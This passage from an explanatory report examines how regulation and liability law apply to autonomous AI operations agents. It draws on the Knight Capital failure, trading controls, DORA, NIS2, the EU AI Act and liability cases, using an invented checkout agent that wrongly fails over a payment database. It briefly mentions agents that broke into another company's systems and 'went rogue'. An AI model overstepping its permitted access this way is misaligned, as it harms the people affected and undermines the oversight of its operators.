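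Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. In late July Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders with that setting activated it on the eighth server. Power Peg had once stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares and never retested Power Peg. The server therefore kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, at an average cost of roughly $10 million a minute.

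Knight's engineers then made things worse by removing the new code, which they suspected, from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers began running Power Peg too. The hypothetical checkout agent made a similar mistake when it rolled back a harmless release, so a company can't assume that people under pressure would have done better.

Knight had some safeguards, but they couldn't stop the unwanted trades. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Staff watched the positions grow on a screen that didn't show the limits. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight had no clear guidance for its engineers on when to disconnect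 a faulty system from the market.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the agency's market access rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight lost on the trades, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason to improve their controls.

### Limits that the firm controls

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, binds US brokers with direct access to an exchange. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires them to set credit or capital limits in advance and reject any order that would exceed those limits. They must also reject orders that look erroneous because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may let a customer that is also a registered broker perform some compliance checks, but it remains responsible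 for them.

The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC treated this as a violation, although it accepted that the wording was an unintentional error. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar error, and all of them believed that Knight complied. An executive's signature is therefore weak evidence that controls work, unless someone has tested them.

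Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that system without checking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. A company that suspends only the action its agent got wrong could make the same mistake.

The EU's equivalent is more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, binds investment firms that use algorithmic trading. A person chosen by senior management must authorise each trading algorithm before the firm deploys it or substantially updates it, but no one has to approve each order. The firm must test the algorithm away from the live market and limit the number and value of its orders. Every year it must check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the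 previous six months.

While the algorithm trades, the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor it in real time, and alerts must arrive within five seconds. The firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, and a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repetitions until a designated employee turns it back on.

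The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) added guidance, which it describes as nonbinding, in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader can't override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader and let the order through if she confirms it. A firm that uses a vendor's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules, and should be able to suspend the algorithm without the vendor's consent. ESMA also warns that many small changes to a model can add up to a material one that nobody has tested.

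ESMA considers a trade algorithmic if an algorithm sets the price, timing or size of the order, even when a trader must authorise it. A firm therefore can't avoid the controls on algorithmic trading by requiring human approval, as in review mode.

### What carries over to production operations

None of these trading rules applies to the invented checkout company, but it could copy several of them.

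| Trading rule | Equivalent for the checkout agent | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| A named person authorises each algorithm | The service owner signs the deployment scope | Hardly at all |
| Limits on the value and number of orders | Limits on how many actions the agent takes and how many machines each one affects | A restart or failover has no price |
| A throttle after repeated executions | The agent stops after one restart and one rollback | Payments may still be failing when it stops |
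| A function that cancels unexecuted orders | A button that blocks all further actions | It can't reverse a completed failover |
| Real-time monitoring by staff | An engineer watches the agent while it works | At 03:12 the engineers are asleep |

The biggest difference is that a failover has no price to compare with a limit. An order to buy 1,000 shares at no more than $20 each can't cost more than $20,000 before fees, so software can check it before sending it. The $400,000 loss in the invented case is an estimate, and the true loss depends on how far behind the standby database is and how many payments are in progress. The company can require the standby to be less than five seconds behind, but this limits the loss only indirectly.

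A trading firm that stops sending orders may miss profits and still has to manage the shares it holds, but it can often wait safely while people investigate. If the checkout agent stops, however, the company may keep losing $500 a minute, so it needs a rule for stopping the agent and a separate plan for restoring payments.

RTS 6 requires staff to monitor a trading algorithm whenever it sends orders, which is stricter supervision than autonomous mode requires. A company that copied this rule would need an engineer on duty all night, who could then approve many of the agent's actions. But a trading algorithm can send thousands of orders before anyone reacts, while the checkout agent is allowed only two actions per incident. A tight limit on actions can reasonably replace some of the monitoring if the possible loss from each action is small.

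Knight lacked guidance on when to disconnect, which is the easiest gap for an operations team to fill. The European Commission also requires trading firms to test their out-of-hours contact procedures, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. The checkout company could run the same test for the people who can suspend its agent.

### What DORA and NIS2 ask of management

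Two EU laws cover the running of production systems. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to banks, payment institutions, investment firms and most other financial firms since January 2025. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, covers sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure, and takes effect through each member state's own law. Financial firms covered by both follow DORA's rules on managing and reporting technology risk.

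DORA gives a firm's management body, usually its board, ultimate responsibility for technology risk. The board must approve and oversee how the firm manages that risk, and its members must keep their knowledge up to date. Directors don't have to sign off the scope of every agent. They could approve a policy on the kinds of action an agent may take alone, and let the owner of a service such as checkout set the agent's scope there. But if a serious failure followed, directors couldn't defend themselves by arguing that they had left the matter to the platform team.

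Under DORA, firms must also record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their systems. The detailed rules require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request and carry it out. In an emergency, the rules allow a firm to make a change first and document, reassess and approve it afterwards. This exception could cover a restart at 03:12, but the firm must already have procedures with adequate safeguards for such changes.

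NIS2 requires management bodies to approve the company's cybersecurity measures, oversee them and take training. Member states must make it possible to hold managers liable if the company breaks these rules. For essential entities, such as large electricity suppliers, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The cybersecurity measures include incident handling and business continuity, so management must also oversee an agent that changes production systems during an outage.

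### When the reporting clock starts

Both laws require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission's *Time limits for the initial notification* (2025) contains DORA's deadlines.

| Report | DORA, major incidents | NIS2, significant incidents |
|---|---|---|
| First | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware |
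| Second | Within 72 hours of the first report | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final | Within a month of the second report | Within a month of the second report |

Suppose the invented company is a payment institution in the EU and lets its agent fail over the payment database. At 03:12 the agent does this wrongly, and some payment records disappear. It switches back at 03:30, and the engineer finds out at 08:00. The company may still have to report the incident, even though it is over and no attacker was involved, because both laws cover accidental failures.

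The company first has to decide whether the incident was major. Under DORA, an accidental incident is generally major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two further thresholds. These include more than two hours of downtime for a critical function, costs above €100,000, harmful data loss, and disruption to more than 10% of the usual daily number of transactions. The wrong failover would probably count as major because it cost $400,000 and left records missing, while a correct restart that ended the outage after two minutes probably would not.

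If the engineer classifies the incident as major at 09:00, the company has until 13:00 to send its first report. It is less clear when the 24-hour outer limit starts, because DORA doesn't specify whether a company becomes aware of an incident when its agent detects it or when a person reads the message. The recitals to a 2024 NIS2 regulation for cloud providers and similar firms offer some help, as they treat a company as aware once it has assessed an event and is reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred. An agent might reach that point within minutes, so the safest approach is to count from 03:12.

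In this example the uncertainty makes no difference, because the 13:00 deadline comes first. The uncertainty could matter if the agent classifies incidents. If the agent's notes labelled the failover "major" at 03:20, a regulator could argue that the four hours ended at 07:20, before anyone had read the notes. The agent should list the thresholds that the incident may have crossed and page a person to classify it. The company shouldn't use this arrangement to delay the decision, since the 24-hour limit still applies. If the company discovers only after those 24 hours that the incident was major, it has four hours from that classification.

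DORA's rules on reporting forms, which Glama reproduces, let a firm combine two or all three of its reports on an incident if it has resumed normal activity or completed its root cause analysis, provided it still meets every deadline.

Under DORA, incidents with the same apparent root cause can together count as one major incident if they occur at least twice in six months and jointly cross the thresholds. Suppose a fault stops checkout for five minutes every night until the agent restarts the service. After 50 nights, the company has had 250 minutes of downtime and lost $125,000, so it may have a major incident to report even though no single night looked serious. The company should therefore review the agent's restarts every month, including those that worked.

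NIS2's test is broader. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the company, or considerable damage to others. An agent's mistake might therefore be reportable even if someone reversed it before customers noticed. The 2024 regulation sets firmer thresholds for some digital businesses. One threshold for cloud providers is a complete outage of more than 30 minutes. An agent that restores service in two minutes could therefore save the provider from having to report the outage.

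These rules may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying incident reporting by having companies use a single entry point to report under several laws (Jaeger, *The European Commission's Digital Package*, 2026). The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 22 October 2026), so the proposal doesn't yet affect the deadlines above.

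### Is an operations agent high-risk?

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. An agent that restarts cloud services falls into this category only if it is intended as a safety component and the infrastructure it helps run is critical.

The Act's recitals define critical digital infrastructure by reference to another EU law, whose list includes cloud services, data centres, internet exchange points and public communications networks. An online shop's checkout isn't on that list, and a company doesn't fall into the category merely because it matters to the economy or many people rely on it.

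The agent must also be a safety component. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines this as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. According to the recitals, safety components of critical infrastructure directly protect its physical integrity, or people and property, but aren't needed for the system to function. Their examples are fire alarm control systems in cloud computing centres and systems that monitor water pressure. The recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity.

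| Invented agent | Critical digital infrastructure? | Safety component? | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts an online shop's checkout | No | No | No |
| Rolls back releases on a public cloud | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |
| Reroutes a phone network that carries emergency calls | Yes | Arguable | Uncertain |
| Controls fire suppression in a cloud data centre | Yes | Yes | Yes |

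The phone network is the hardest case because an agent's mistake could leave someone unable to call an ambulance, which endangers health. But the agent's purpose is to keep the network running, and the recitals' examples are much closer to alarms than to traffic management. A cloud customer could also argue that deleting a database endangers property, but reading "property" to include any business data would make many ordinary IT tools high-risk, which seems broader than the intent of the recitals.

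The Act also exempts some systems in the listed categories if they pose no significant risk, such as those that only prepare material for a human assessment. An agent that investigates with read-only access could qualify, but one that carries out its own decisions would find it much harder.

Official guidance on classifying high-risk systems came late. It was still unpublished when EU negotiators agreed to amend the Act in May 2026, according to Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării*. AI that trades securities isn't on the high-risk list either, as ESMA points out, although the list is reviewed every year. The Act's categories focus on safety and fundamental rights, so software can cause losses on Knight's scale without being classified as high-risk.

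### Does oversight mean approving every action?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The oversight measures should match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it operates.

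Under Article 26, the deploying company must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both provider and deployer, and must then comply with both articles.

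Neither article requires human approval of every action. The strongest evidence for this reading is Article 14's rule for AI that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Legislators would have had little reason to write that rule if Article 14 already required approval of everything a high-risk system did. Article 14 also refers to levels of autonomy, which suggests that legislators expected some systems to act alone.

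This doesn't mean that a high-risk agent could work unsupervised all night. A stop button gives little protection if the agent finishes in two minutes and the only person who can press it needs 25. The company would have to argue that the control plane, the limits on the agent and the ability to reverse its actions together make oversight effective. That argument is fairly strong for a restart and weak for an action that nobody can undo. Adding an approval step wouldn't necessarily satisfy Article 14 either, because people often approve dangerous requests from agents.

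The duties for high-risk systems in this category were due to begin in August 2026. *Digital Omnibus On AI* (De Smedt, 2026) reported a provisional deal to postpone them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The National Law Review reported that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. DORA and NIS2 already apply, so an operator of critical infrastructure can't wait until December 2027 to put controls on its agent.

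### Official guidance on agents

Governments have also begun to publish advice specifically for AI agents, all of it voluntary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, assign responsibility to named people or teams, and identify which actions a person must approve, such as high-stakes or irreversible ones. It also recommends checking whether human oversight remains effective over time. Testing approvers with planted errors is one way to do this.

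In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on identity. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations should identify agents, decide what they may access, and trace their actions back to the people who authorised them. The paper proposed a project and asked for comments as a step towards guidance, but it did not set a standard that a company could follow. The checkout company would benefit most from a common way to link an agent's identity to a signed authorisation.

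Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in 2026. They recommend starting with low-risk tasks, giving agents as little access as possible and keeping human approval for high-impact actions. Their advice is consistent with the invented checkout authorisation and more cautious than Microsoft's advice on severe outages.

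Ignoring this advice would not by itself break any law. But DORA and NIS2 leave much of the detail to the company's judgement, and a supervisor investigating a bad failover could reasonably ask why the company let its agent do something that several governments had advised against.

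## Legal liability to customers and third parties

A fine from a regulator doesn't repay anyone who lost money in an outage. Suppose the invented company had allowed its agent to fail over the payment database, and the agent did so wrongly at 03:12. The mistake prolongs the outage, and a furniture shop that takes payments through the company loses $6,000 in sales. The shop also ships $9,000 of goods for orders marked as paid, although the customers' cards were never charged. It wants to recover the $15,000.

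A customer or third party harmed by an AI agent can't sue the agent, because only a legal person can owe damages. A legal person is a human being or an organisation that the law treats as one, such as a company. Software is neither, and it has no money. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of judges, lawyers and academics, starts from the same premise in its legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, 7 July 2026). The statement doesn't bind courts, but they will probably consult it.

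The shop could sue the agent's vendor, the developer of the underlying model or the payments company that deployed the agent. It has a contract only with the payments company. The UKJT expects contracts to settle most disputes about AI, but this contract may exclude or cap the payments company's liability, and it gives the shop no claim against the vendor or the developer. The shop therefore also needs to know what it can claim without a contract.

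### Was the company careless?

Claimants usually sue for negligence. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a claimant in England must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss. American courts apply a similar test.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of care as a formula, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution when:

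*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of that harm. Suppose the agent fails over the database twice a month and is wrong one time in ten, and that checking how far the standby is behind would stop half of those mistakes. The check would prevent about 1.2 wrong failovers a year. At $400,000 each, those failovers would cost $480,000 a year, far more than the company would spend on building the check.

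A court applying Hand's formula would also include other people's losses in *L*, which the company's own break-even calculation counted only if the company had to pay for them. The court would also count whatever merchants gain when the agent ends an outage early.

Granting the permission may itself have been careless. If the company allowed failovers after seeing the agent make 40 good proposals in a row, it had fewer than half of the clean runs needed to show that the failovers would break even. A commentary in the National Law Review warns companies that their testing procedures and safeguards will become exhibits in court. The signed authorisation would show that the person who signed it had considered the risk, but also how little testing they had relied on.

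It would be hard to justify having no rule for what the agent does when nobody answers, because writing one takes almost no effort. But the shop would also have to show that the missing rule made a difference. Courts normally ask whether the loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's carelessness. If a careful company could just as well have written a rule that let the agent act after ten minutes without an answer, the shop might have lost the same $15,000 even with a rule in place.

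A company can also be negligent by not automating. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) says that a professional may be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it. Judge Learned Hand decided a similar question in 1932, after two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but he still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible device.

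For checkout, this argument is strongest for restarts, where a mistake does far less harm than a delay. It is weak for failovers, because no published trial shows that a language-model agent can perform them safely in production. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* also notes that courts may sometimes conclude that a professional should not have used AI at all. The company could therefore be criticized for automating too much or too little, which is another reason to record why it chose each permission.

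### Proving what caused the loss

The shop has no access to the agent's logs, so it may struggle to prove why the failover went wrong. If the company failed to keep relevant records, an English court may draw inferences against it or treat the shop's evidence more generously, according to A&O Shearman. Experts could also give evidence based on replays of the agent's decision.

Several failures may have combined, such as the company omitting a check, the vendor's software misreading the standby's status, and a monitoring supplier delivering its data late. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that English law relaxes the "but for" test when several careless parties contribute to a single harm and no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The shop might then need to show only that a party's carelessness "materially contributed" to the damage. Courts have used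 this approach in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases, and the UKJT sees no reason in principle why it couldn't apply to AI.

The company might argue that the agent's decision broke the chain of causation between the company's carelessness and the loss. The UKJT considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for an AI's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* summarises this as meaning that developers become more likely to be liable as their systems become more autonomous. That goes further than the passage it quotes, which also makes liability depend on the system's limitations and on how closely people supervised it or should have supervised it.

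The passage also does not seem to create liability without fault. Freshfields places it under causation, and the UKJT's general position is that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls". Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, likewise says that a claimant is unlikely to succeed just by showing that an agent "went rogue". The claimant would have to prove that the operator was careless in guarding against the breach, limiting its spread or dealing with it afterwards.

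If the shop noticed that the new orders had no payment reference and shipped them anyway, a court could hold it partly responsible for the $9,000 and reduce its damages. The UKJT gives failing to intervene when errors first emerge as an example of such contributory negligence.

### When the only loss is money

Even if the shop proves carelessness, courts in England and the United States generally won't let it recover in negligence for purely economic loss, which is loss that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to its property. This rule defeats many claims arising from outages.

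The 1973 English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin* shows how the rule works. A contractor carelessly cut a power cable, and a steel factory lost electricity for more than 14 hours. The factory recovered £368 for the metal in its furnace at the time and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 profit it lost on four more batches it couldn't make during the outage, because that loss didn't result from damage to its property. The furniture shop's $6,000 in lost sales is the same kind of loss.

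The main exception requires a special relationship. According to HSF Kramer's summary of the UKJT's account, one party must have assumed a responsibility to the other. The shop could argue that the payments company took responsibility for recording its payments accurately. But a court may be reluctant to use negligence to give the shop more than it agreed to in its contract.

California's highest court applied a similar rule in 2019 to a gas leak that had driven thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles. Local businesses lost customers for months, but the court held that they couldn't recover those losses by suing for negligence without property damage, personal injury or a special relationship with the gas company. The court worried that one accident can cause financial losses to so many people, in such varied ways, that nobody can say where liability should end.

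That concern is weaker when the payments company is the defendant, because it has a list of its merchants and knows roughly how much each one sells. It is stronger when the vendor is the defendant, because the vendor may not know who its customers' merchants are, let alone what an outage would cost them.

The rule also varies by country. French law has no general bar on recovering purely economic losses, while German law usually requires damage to a protected interest such as health or property. The shop's chance of recovering $6,000 may therefore depend more on where the case is heard than on how the agent behaved.

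### The vendor and the model developer

The vendor is more likely than the payments company to defeat the shop's claim, mainly because the vendor has never dealt with the shop. If the shop could get past the economic-loss rule, it might still have a reasonable case against the vendor. The UKJT thinks that developers of narrowly targeted applications are more exposed than developers of general-purpose models because they can foresee how people will use their products. A company that sells an agent for repairing production systems knows that a wrong repair can stop a customer's service.

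In a UKJT example described by A&O Shearman, the developer of a tool that helps radiologists read scans may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. Errors are similarly hard to detect when an incident-response agent sends a convincing but mistaken diagnosis to an engineer who has just woken up. A claimant might also examine the vendor's default settings, such as Microsoft's choice of autonomous mode for new incident response plans, and how clearly the vendor explained them.

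The UKJT adds that a developer may be more likely to have assumed a duty if it has updated its software to deal with risks. This has some support from a 2023 case in which England's Court of Appeal found it arguable that developers who controlled and updated cryptocurrency software owed duties to its users. It seems to give vendors a reason to leave known faults unfixed, but A&O Shearman argues that doing so would make an accident more likely, and could itself be a breach if a court found that the vendor owed a duty anyway.

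The model developer is the least promising defendant. Customers may use its model for anything from writing poems to repairing databases, so it can argue that it couldn't have foreseen this particular use. That argument is much weaker if the developer also sells the agent, because it then knows what the model is for.

### Does the agent's mistake count as the company's?

An employer is normally liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, a rule called vicarious liability. If the on-call engineer had carelessly failed over the wrong database herself, the shop wouldn't need to show that the company had chosen, trained or supervised her badly. Mishcon de Reya reports that the UKJT doesn't extend vicarious liability to AI, because a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is also liable. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses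 AI carelessly.

Replacing an engineer with an agent could therefore make the shop's claim harder to prove. The shop would have to show that people were careless weeks earlier, when they chose the agent, tested it and set its limits, instead of showing that one engineer was careless that night. If those earlier decisions were reasonable, the shop may recover nothing in negligence, even if the agent did something that no careful engineer would have done.

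The law closes this gap for some duties, which English lawyers call non-delegable. A hospital must keep its patients safe whoever does the work, so it may be liable for a patient's injury even if it took reasonable care in choosing the AI. If an agent took a hospital's medication records offline and a patient received the wrong dose, the patient might be able to rely on this rule. A payments company probably owes no such duty to a furniture shop.

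American statutes on electronic contracts assign responsibility more clearly, but only for contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treats an electronic agent as a tool of whoever uses it, and Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* says that every state except New York has adopted it. Under the *Automated Transactions* section of Minnesota's version, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. If the checkout agent rents $20,000 of extra server capacity at 03:12, the company probably can't refuse to pay by arguing that its engineers were asleep. The Act doesn't determine who pays a merchant after a bad failover, because a failover isn't a contract.

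### What *Moffatt v. Air Canada* settles

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its AI concerns the chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Another page on the site, which the chatbot linked to, said the airline wouldn't consider requests made after the journey. Air Canada refused him a refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what its representatives, including a chatbot, had told him.

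In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that Moffatt, a customer the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. Air Canada had to pay him C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

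The tribunal found Air Canada itself liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning it had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its statements were accurate. The tribunal didn't apply agency law or treat the chatbot as an employee. It decided the case, a small claim, without an oral hearing. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the decision gives little guidance on how well such terms would protect a company.

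*Moffatt* could help the furniture shop recover part of its loss. Suppose the agent posted on the company's status page at 03:15 that it had recorded every payment, and the shop shipped the $9,000 of goods because of that message. Courts can award damages for a purely economic loss if the claimant reasonably relied on a careless statement by someone who had assumed responsibility for it. The agent's message might therefore expose the company to a claim that the failover alone would not. *Moffatt* wouldn't help the shop recover the $6,000 in sales that it would have lost whatever the agent posted.

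An English court might not follow *Moffatt*. HSF Kramer says that no English authority has established that an AI tool can make a statement on a company's behalf, though the UKJT thinks courts are more likely to accept that it can when the company presents the tool as its authorised representative. Labelling the update as written by software and not checked by anyone would help the company's defence. Letting the agent post only facts that the control plane has checked, such as the percentage of payments succeeding, would be safer still.

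Little case law covers the actions of AI systems, as opposed to their statements. Pinsent Masons says that courts have examined liability for AI-related harm in only a few cases. Morgan's *Who pays when AI gets it wrong?* (2026) reports that English judgments have mostly concerned the use of AI in litigation itself, such as invented citations, and predicts that claims over harm caused by AI will take time to reach the courts. Neither source discusses a decision involving an agent that repairs production systems.

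### Product liability in the European Union

In a product liability claim under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the claimant has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive explicitly counts software as a product and covers products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026.

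The directive seems at first to fit incident-response agents well. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must take into account any ability to keep learning after release. The court must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. A vendor can't escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after release if it came from a software update under the vendor's control. A company that develops an agent for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

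The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive technical difficulty in proving them. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

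But only natural persons can suffer damage that the directive covers, and it excludes most of what businesses lose in an outage.

| Invented loss | Does the directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The furniture company's $6,000 in lost sales | No | The shop is a company, and its loss doesn't result from an injury or from damage to private property or data |
| A self-employed carpenter's deleted order records | No | He is a natural person, but he uses the data professionally |
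| A family's photographs, deleted by an agent at a storage service | Yes, if a defective product caused the loss | The family doesn't use the photographs professionally |
| A flooded house, after an agent disables its heating controls and the pipes burst | Yes, if a defective product caused the loss | The house is private property |

The furniture shop therefore can't use the directive against the payments company, the vendor or the model developer. The family could claim under it, and no contract term could limit that claim. A mistake by another party, such as the storage service, wouldn't reduce what the vendor owed the family. The vendor could then recover a share from that party if national law allowed it.

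The United Kingdom's equivalent, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, is narrower. It generally applies to AI only when the AI forms part of a physical product, so it wouldn't cover an agent sold as an online service. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing whether this should change.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, to help claimants prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and Mishcon de Reya confirms that the EU has dropped it. The furniture shop might not have gained much from the directive anyway, because a checkout agent probably isn't high-risk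 and the proposal wouldn't have changed national rules on which kinds of loss a claimant can recover.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from asserting, as a defense, that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law covers the payments company, the vendor and the model developer.

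*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) quotes Krell as saying she wrote the bill partly because chatbots had encouraged children to harm themselves. The bill's wording is broad enough to also cover a database failover by an AI agent.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". A defendant can still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of any other person or entity. Senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify its effect on such defences and evidence (California Legislature, *AB 316*, 2025).

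The furniture shop's case shows how narrow the ban is. The payments company couldn't argue that nobody is liable because the agent chose the failover. It could still argue that the vendor had hidden a fault, that the shop had ignored a warning, or that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The last argument is close to the forbidden one, since autonomous software is by definition somewhat unpredictable. A court could distinguish them by asking whether the company should have foreseen the general kind of mistake. Any company that lets an agent fail over a database can foresee that the agent will sometimes choose the wrong moment, even if the company can't foresee the agent's reasoning.

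AB 316 also doesn't create a claim. The shop still has to prove that the defendant failed to use ordinary care, California's general standard, and it has to overcome the rule on purely economic loss.

### Fault, strict liability or agency

Legal scholars disagree about whether these rules assign losses to the right party. A common starting point is Guido Calabresi's idea, in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), that the law should make whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply pay for it. For a failover with badly chosen limits, that is usually the deploying company, which knows how its database works and decides what the agent may do. But if the agent misreads every customer's standby database in the same way, the vendor can fix the fault once for everyone.

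Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), propose judging AI by objective standards of behaviour, since it has no intentions for a court to examine. They also argue that a company shouldn't be able to reduce its duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. In the checkout example, a court following this principle could ask what a careful engineer would have done with the same evidence. If the engineer would have refused the failover, the company would be liable, even if it had tested the agent thoroughly.

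Judging an agent by the standard of a human engineer would close the gap left by vicarious liability, but that standard may be too lenient in some cases and too strict in others. An agent can read thousands of log entries in two minutes and still miss something obvious to a person.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains why lawyers can't simply apply the rest of agency law to AI agents. Companies control human agents by giving them incentives, monitoring their work and penalising disloyalty. Kolt argues that these methods may fail with AI agents, which act very quickly and at great scale and can't always explain their decisions. He calls for new technical and legal arrangements that make agents' activities visible and allocate liability for them. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, goes further, arguing that the law could impose duties directly on AI agents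 without making them legal persons or giving them rights. A person or company would still have to pay when an agent broke one of those duties.

The economic case for strict liability, under which the company pays even if it was careful, comes from Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980). Negligence encourages people to take care but not to limit how often they do something risky. Suppose a careful company's agent fails over the database correctly 98% of the time. The company's average gain per failover is:

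0.98 × $11,500 − 0.02 × $400,000 = $3,270

Suppose that each wrong failover also costs merchants $300,000 that they can't recover. This adds an average loss of $6,000 to each failover, so the policy costs the company and its merchants a combined $2,730 per failover. A court could in theory call the whole policy careless, but courts tend to look for a missing precaution. Under strict liability the company would pay the $6,000 and would stop allowing the failovers. If merchants gain more than about $2,800 from each correct failover because their sales resume sooner, the policy produces a combined gain.

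Strict liability could also distort the choice between acting and waiting. If the company must pay merchants for every mistake its agent makes but owes them nothing when its engineer takes 25 minutes to respond, it may leave checkout down even when acting would be better for everyone. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supports strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe, but the argument is much weaker for an agent that restarts one program at a time.

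| Rule | Who has a reason to prevent the harm | What the merchant must prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
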